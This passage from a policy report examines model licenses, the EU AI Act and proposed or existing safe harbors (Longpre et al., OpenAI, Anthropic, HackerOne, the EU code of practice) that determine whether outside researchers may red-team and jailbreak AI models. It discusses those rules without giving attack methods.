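The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework lists the parts of a model release, matches them with suitable licenses and sorts releases into three tiers by how much the publisher shares. According to Dolan, academics who wanted to use the framework struggled to work out which license to use for each part. They asked for one license for the whole release, which became part of the case for OpenMDW. LF AI & Data, the foundation's AI branch, recommends OpenMDW partly because it places no restrictions on model outputs.

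### ModelGo's licenses

The ModelGo researchers also want licenses to settle points that software licenses leave open, such as whether a model trained on another model's answers counts as a derivative. They worked with a Singapore law firm on a family of licenses that, like Creative Commons licenses, are built by combining a few elements. ModelGo Zero imposes no conditions, while ModelGo Attribution requires people who share the model to include the license and give credit.

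Public review has made these licenses more favorable to people who build on a model's outputs. An early draft of ModelGo Zero restricted outputs. In the second resubmission to the OSI, *ModelGo Zero License, Version 2.0*, Duan removed those restrictions and narrowed the definition of a derivative to models meant to behave like the original. The third resubmission excluded from that definition models made by distillation (training on another model's outputs). This change settles the question that ModelGo's own program left open for SmolLM, but only for models released under these licenses.

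Even a harmless mention of outputs can raise doubts about users' rights. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who commented on the drafts, asked whether the liability section's reference to outputs might imply that users had no right to produce them. OpenMDW avoids this problem by expressly leaving outputs unrestricted.

Other licenses in the family are stricter. According to *ModelGo License*, the National University of Singapore's project page, some ban commercial use or the sharing of derivatives and require credit to the model when someone publishes its outputs as a dataset. Crediting the model would be a small burden for someone publishing a red-teaming dataset, and it would help readers see where each answer came from. A ban on sharing derivatives would stop a researcher from releasing a test model with a known flaw.

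The ModelGo licenses have had little effect so far. The December 2025 submission reported that no project used them, and the OSI had been reviewing them since February 2025. In July 2026 Duan complained about the committee's silence. Smith (2026), in *ModelGo Zero License (MG0-2.0) AND ModelGo Attribution License (MG-BY-2.0)*, replied for the OSI that repeated revisions were part of the reason and that its board would consider the licenses on September 24. OpenMDW spread before its approval because Nvidia adopted it, while ModelGo had no large publisher supporting it.

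An evaluator would know from OSI approval that a license doesn't discriminate against people or purposes. The OSI judges licenses written for AI by both its software definition and its AI definition, according to a message from Smith quoted in *For Approval* (Fontana, 2026). But a developer can use an approved license and still withhold the training information that the AI definition requires.

### License identifiers

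Software can sort thousands of licenses only if each has a recognized name. SPDX, the index Oderinwale and colleagues used to start their collection, gives licenses short identifiers and stores their texts. SPDX's *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0* gives the full text of OpenMDW version 1.0, which has the identifier OpenMDW-1.0. A separate machine-readable SPDX record lists that version as not approved by the OSI.

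Version 1.1 was not yet on the list in August 2026, when Dolan's submission suggested "LicenseRef-OpenMDW-1.1" as a temporary name. Only version 1.1 ends people's rights after a copyright suit, so an audit that grouped both versions under "OpenMDW" would miss that difference.

License identifiers work for restrictive licenses too. An evaluator's script could use them to flag every model labeled with the Llama 4 license and skip those labeled Apache. The script would still repeat any mistake in the publisher's label, as with OpenSeek-Small-v1, and it couldn't detect a change to a use policy that the license only links to.

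### The EU's conditions for open source models

The EU's AI Act gives developers a legal reason to choose an open license. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. The Act waives both duties if developers release the model under a free and open source license that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

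The waiver doesn't apply to models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so it excludes some of the models evaluators most want to examine. Developers that qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

MIT and Apache 2.0 clearly allow everything on the Act's list. Custom licenses fit the list less easily, especially those like Llama 4's that give many Europeans no right to use the model. If a developer adopts a standard license to qualify, outside testers gain the right to run, change and share the model.

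The waiver disadvantages some makers of safety tools. A company that builds a commercial filter on a qualifying model has no right to information the developer would otherwise owe it, although some of that information may be public anyway. Academic testers lose less, because the Act requires developers to inform companies that build on a model, not people who only test it.

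## Is there a common permission for safety testing?

Developers could keep their own licenses and still give outside testers the same rights if each promised not to act against people who test its models in good faith. Such a promise, which lawyers call a safe harbor, would override any prohibitions in the license or terms of service.

For work on several models, the effect is easy to write down. If license *i* permits the set of acts *P*ᵢ, and every developer adds the same research permission *R*, a researcher who needs all *n* models may do:

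(*P*₁ ∪ *R*) ∩ (*P*₂ ∪ *R*) ∩ … ∩ (*P*ₙ ∪ *R*) = (*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ) ∪ *R*

She keeps all of *R* however many models she adds, unless a developer refuses to join. She then loses the parts of *R* that the developer's license forbids, at least for work that involves its model. She still takes on the duties in every license unless the promise waives them too. For example, a research permission might let her attack Llama 4, but she would probably still have to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any classifier she trained on its answers and published.

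### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues drafted the best-known version in March 2024, for developers to adopt voluntarily. They borrowed from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly, and from a 2022 proposal to protect research on social media platforms. Their draft has a legal part and a technical part because a company can respond to unwelcome research by suing the researcher or closing their account.

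In the legal part, the developer promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for disclosing flaws. It also makes four more specific promises:

- It will not bring a claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law against breaking technical locks on copyrighted works.
- It will treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.
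- It will waive any terms of use that would forbid the research, for the purposes of that research only.
- If someone else sues the researcher, it will make known that she acted in good faith.

The waiver of terms probably matters most, because neither law is likely to apply to a tester who only uses prompts to get past a model's refusals, but the terms of most hosted models forbid this.

In the technical part, the developer promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It agrees not to limit research on the grounds that the findings might hurt the company, and to run an access program in which independent reviewers decide on applications promptly. It must also offer a transparent appeal and restore access to researchers it has wrongly penalized.

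In return, researchers must stay within the systems the developer has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or other people's use of it. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They must also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publication would be illegal. The protection covers research into both traditional security flaws and any behavior that the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or abusive images.

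Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. They start from the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith research, which requires a researcher to test in a way designed to avoid harm and to use the results mainly to improve safety. If she and the company disagreed about whether she had done so, she would have to be able to justify her conduct in court. That would be hard without a lawyer, but the company couldn't withdraw the protection merely by declaring that it doubts her motives.

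### Would people with bad intentions claim the protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection depends on what a person did, which others judge afterward, so someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could not qualify just by saying he was red teaming. A person who broke the law, kept his discovery secret or sold it would not be protected, and the company could still sue him. The company would also remain as free as before to look for misuse.

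This answer works well for lawsuits, because they always come after the event. It works less well for account suspensions, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to cut off a suspicious user, before anyone can judge what the user did with the model's output. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest two ways to handle it.

One way to protect safety researchers' access to models is to approve them in advance. Universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers, would vet applicants. Developers would give each of these organizations its own access keys, and the organization would be responsible for any misuse traced to them. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The other way is to review suspensions afterward,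 with published criteria, a deadline and reasons for each decision.

A researcher who isn't affiliated with a university or nonprofit would mostly depend on the second, unless a partner agreed to vouch for her. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies could choose very few partners or exclude the more critical ones.

The draft does not require developers to turn off their safety filters. Someone who falsely claimed the protection would therefore get the same filtered answers as any other customer, which weakens the objection.

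### Criminal law and other people's rights

A developer can give up only its own claims, so it cannot stop prosecutors from charging researchers with crimes. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries, whatever the purpose, and some violations of hacking and copyright laws are crimes too. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty company HackerOne, said that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For instance, a study of whether a model gives worse advice to women is not obviously security research.

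Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance on testing for illegal content and to protect it in law where necessary. Three of them made a related case to Congress that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect people who look for security flaws but has not done the same for AI safety research.

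The promise also doesn't bind other companies. Suppose a startup has fine-tuned a developer's model and a cloud company hosts the result. An evaluator who attacks that model might need a safe harbor from all three.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise now

OpenAI acted first, after seeing an early draft of the proposal. It extended the safe harbor in its bug bounty, a program that pays for reports of flaws, to "model issues research". Jailbreaks and harmful answers earned no reward, and researchers had to report them through a separate form, but the safe harbor appears to have covered the research. The bounty's rules took precedence over any conflicting OpenAI agreement. Researchers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI let them disclose it, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

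It is unclear how much of the earlier promise still applies, because OpenAI's current usage policy bans unsolicited safety testing except by approved partners. An academic may jailbreak a GPT model without OpenAI's approval only if the promise still stands and overrides the ban, which her university's lawyers would want confirmed in writing.

OpenAI's newer programs cover selected kinds of testing. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty, which covers problems such as planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns.

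Anthropic's safe harbor is narrower. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into flaws in its websites and computer systems, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic generally presumes good faith if a researcher follows its rules, but it remains the sole judge of good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to drop that condition most of all. The May 2026 terms of Anthropic's bug bounty still gave the company the sole say and still excluded jailbreaks.

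In both documents, Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks they find. But the usage policy forbids jailbreaking without prior authorization, and the safe harbor doesn't cover it, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be reporting her own breach. Anthropic would have little reason to punish her for a helpful email, but she would still be relying on its goodwill, which a safe harbor is supposed to make unnecessary.

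Researchers can get permission through Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which focuses on biological threats and pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Anthropic chooses the participants, gives them free access to a test version of its latest safeguards, and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers would usually have to stay silent for only 90 days.

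Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The brief's writers had helped write the proposal, so they had an interest in showing that developers had not done enough, but the later policies of OpenAI and Anthropic give little reason to disagree.

### HackerOne's standard statement

HackerOne runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, including Anthropic. In January, HackerOne (2026) released a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers can adopt, modeled on its 2022 safe harbor for ordinary security research. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith researchers from terms that would interfere with their work. It also promises not to sue or report them, even for bypassing technical protections, and to speak up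 for them if someone else sues.

The statement covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". HackerOne confirms in its guidance that this includes attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also says there that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw the protection afterward. Neither rule appears in the statement, so it is uncertain whether they would bind a company that had adopted only the statement.

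The biggest gap is account suspension, which the statement doesn't mention. A company that has waived its terms for a researcher would have trouble justifying a ban for breaching them. But developers often reserve the right to suspend accounts on suspicion, before anyone has worked out whether the research was in good faith.

The statement protects only research that people report to the company while its program is running. It does not protect a tester who goes straight to a newspaper. Training a competing product may also count as bad faith, which could worry someone who uses the answers of a company's model to build a safety filter if that company sells one too.

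HackerOne compares its statement to Creative Commons and open source licenses. An evaluator would read it once, then look for the badge that marks companies that have adopted it. Standard licenses were meant to bring the same benefit, but here developers don't need to change their licenses. The benefit depends on adoption, and the January announcement named no adopters. HackerOne applies its older statement to new programs by default, but customers have to opt in to the AI one.

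Anthropic may not have adopted the AI safe harbor. The field for it is blank in HackerOne's record of the company's May 2026 terms. That isn't proof, since the field for the older safe harbor is also blank, but Anthropic's exclusion of jailbreaks seems inconsistent with adopting a statement that covers them. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI, for example, picks the members of its red teaming network and decides which of them to call on, and some may work for it only five to ten hours a year.

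### Open-weight licenses

No widely used open-weight license seems to contain a safe harbor for safety research. MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW hardly need one, because they don't forbid the research. Custom licenses that ban bypassing safeguards do need one. The closest thing to a safe harbor is Meta's offer to consider requests case by case.

HackerOne's statement might not cover tests on downloaded models, even if Meta or Tencent adopted it. It applies to systems "owned or controlled by us", and a developer doesn't control a copy of its model that runs on a university's computers. Whether the developer owns that copy depends partly on whether copyright covers model weights, which is unsettled. Permitting safety testing in the license itself would avoid this problem.

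Such a clause could simply promise not to sue or end the license over good-faith testing. The technical half of the 2024 proposal would mostly be unnecessary, since no developer can suspend an account on someone else's machine. If the promise extended to people outside the licensed territory, the testing company in Paris could try to break Llama 4's safeguards without a full license. Meta might resist that part, given its stated worries about European regulation. The clause would also have to cover publication of the modified model so that other researchers could repeat the test.

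### Public rules

Developers can change or withdraw their own promises. Public authorities have started to require, negotiate or consider measures that could help outside testers, but most help only testers a developer has chosen.

| Measure | Who benefits | Which models | Unaffiliated academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluators a developer accepts | Signatories' models with systemic risk | May apply, but have no right to a place |
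| US copyright exemptions | Anyone who meets the conditions | Potentially any, but no exemption is specific to AI safety research | Would benefit like anyone else |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Those of large frontier developers | No direct benefit |
| White House commitments | Auditors that six companies hire | Those of the six companies | No direct benefit |

### The EU's code of practice

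The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses that risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how these developers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a Georgetown research center, regulators will presume that a developer who follows the code complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta declined to sign.

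Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified outside evaluators test a model as part of its risk assessment. The developer may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

The chapter also covers testing after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning where that exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators usually lack access to this last version when a hosted model is filtered. Developers must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

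The developer may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they found. Technical action presumably includes closing their accounts. The evaluators' duties are much like those in the 2024 proposal. They may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

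Several leading developers have already accepted something close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, at least for people they select. The promise appears to cover only evaluators who have received access under the code, so anyone else who jailbreaks the public version of the same model would probably not qualify. The code is also about systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so someone who studies whether a model misreads the emotions of certain groups may struggle to show that the code covers her work.

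Charnock and colleagues note that the code asks for "appropriate" access, which it defines only as best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match these standards to their three access levels, so that access to prompts and outputs with minimal information is enough for "best practice". If regulators agree, a developer could comply in some cases without letting evaluators look inside the model.

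The EU's AI Office could enforce the Act's duties on these developers only from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it interprets such wording. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Until then, an evaluator comparing a new model with its predecessor may have a claim to access only the new one.

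### US copyright exemptions

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201, the ban on breaking technical locks. One exemption already protects good-faith security research. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another so that researchers could investigate bias in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also urged the Office to extend the existing exemption to AI safety.

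The Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption in October 2024. It did not think section 1201 was stopping researchers. The obstacles they described, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from copyright law would not have removed them.

The refusal probably made little difference to most testers. The Office's view that getting past a model's safeguards doesn't violate section 1201 offers some reassurance, though a court could disagree. An exemption would have given firmer protection and, unlike the other public measures, would have covered a lone academic as much as an invited auditor. But it wouldn't have stopped developers from enforcing contracts or banning accounts. These exemptions also can't authorize people to distribute tools for breaking digital locks, which might matter to a researcher who publishes her attack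 code. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Auditors that developers hire

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

A federal arrangement could bring auditors in sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in September, so missing the deadline would not necessarily break any law.

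An auditor with a contract doesn't need a safe harbor, because the contract can override the usage policy. It can also give the auditor access to internal records that outside testers can't see, such as incident reports or unpublished test results. Access to these records may be more useful for holding a developer to its own safety promises than permission to jailbreak its chatbot.

Such an auditor is less free than an academic in other ways. Longpre and colleagues point to well-known conflicts of interest when a company helps choose its auditor. The contract may also restrict what the auditor can publish, and an auditor who checks a company's procedures may never attack its models. Much will depend on the standards auditors apply. In the federal case, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.
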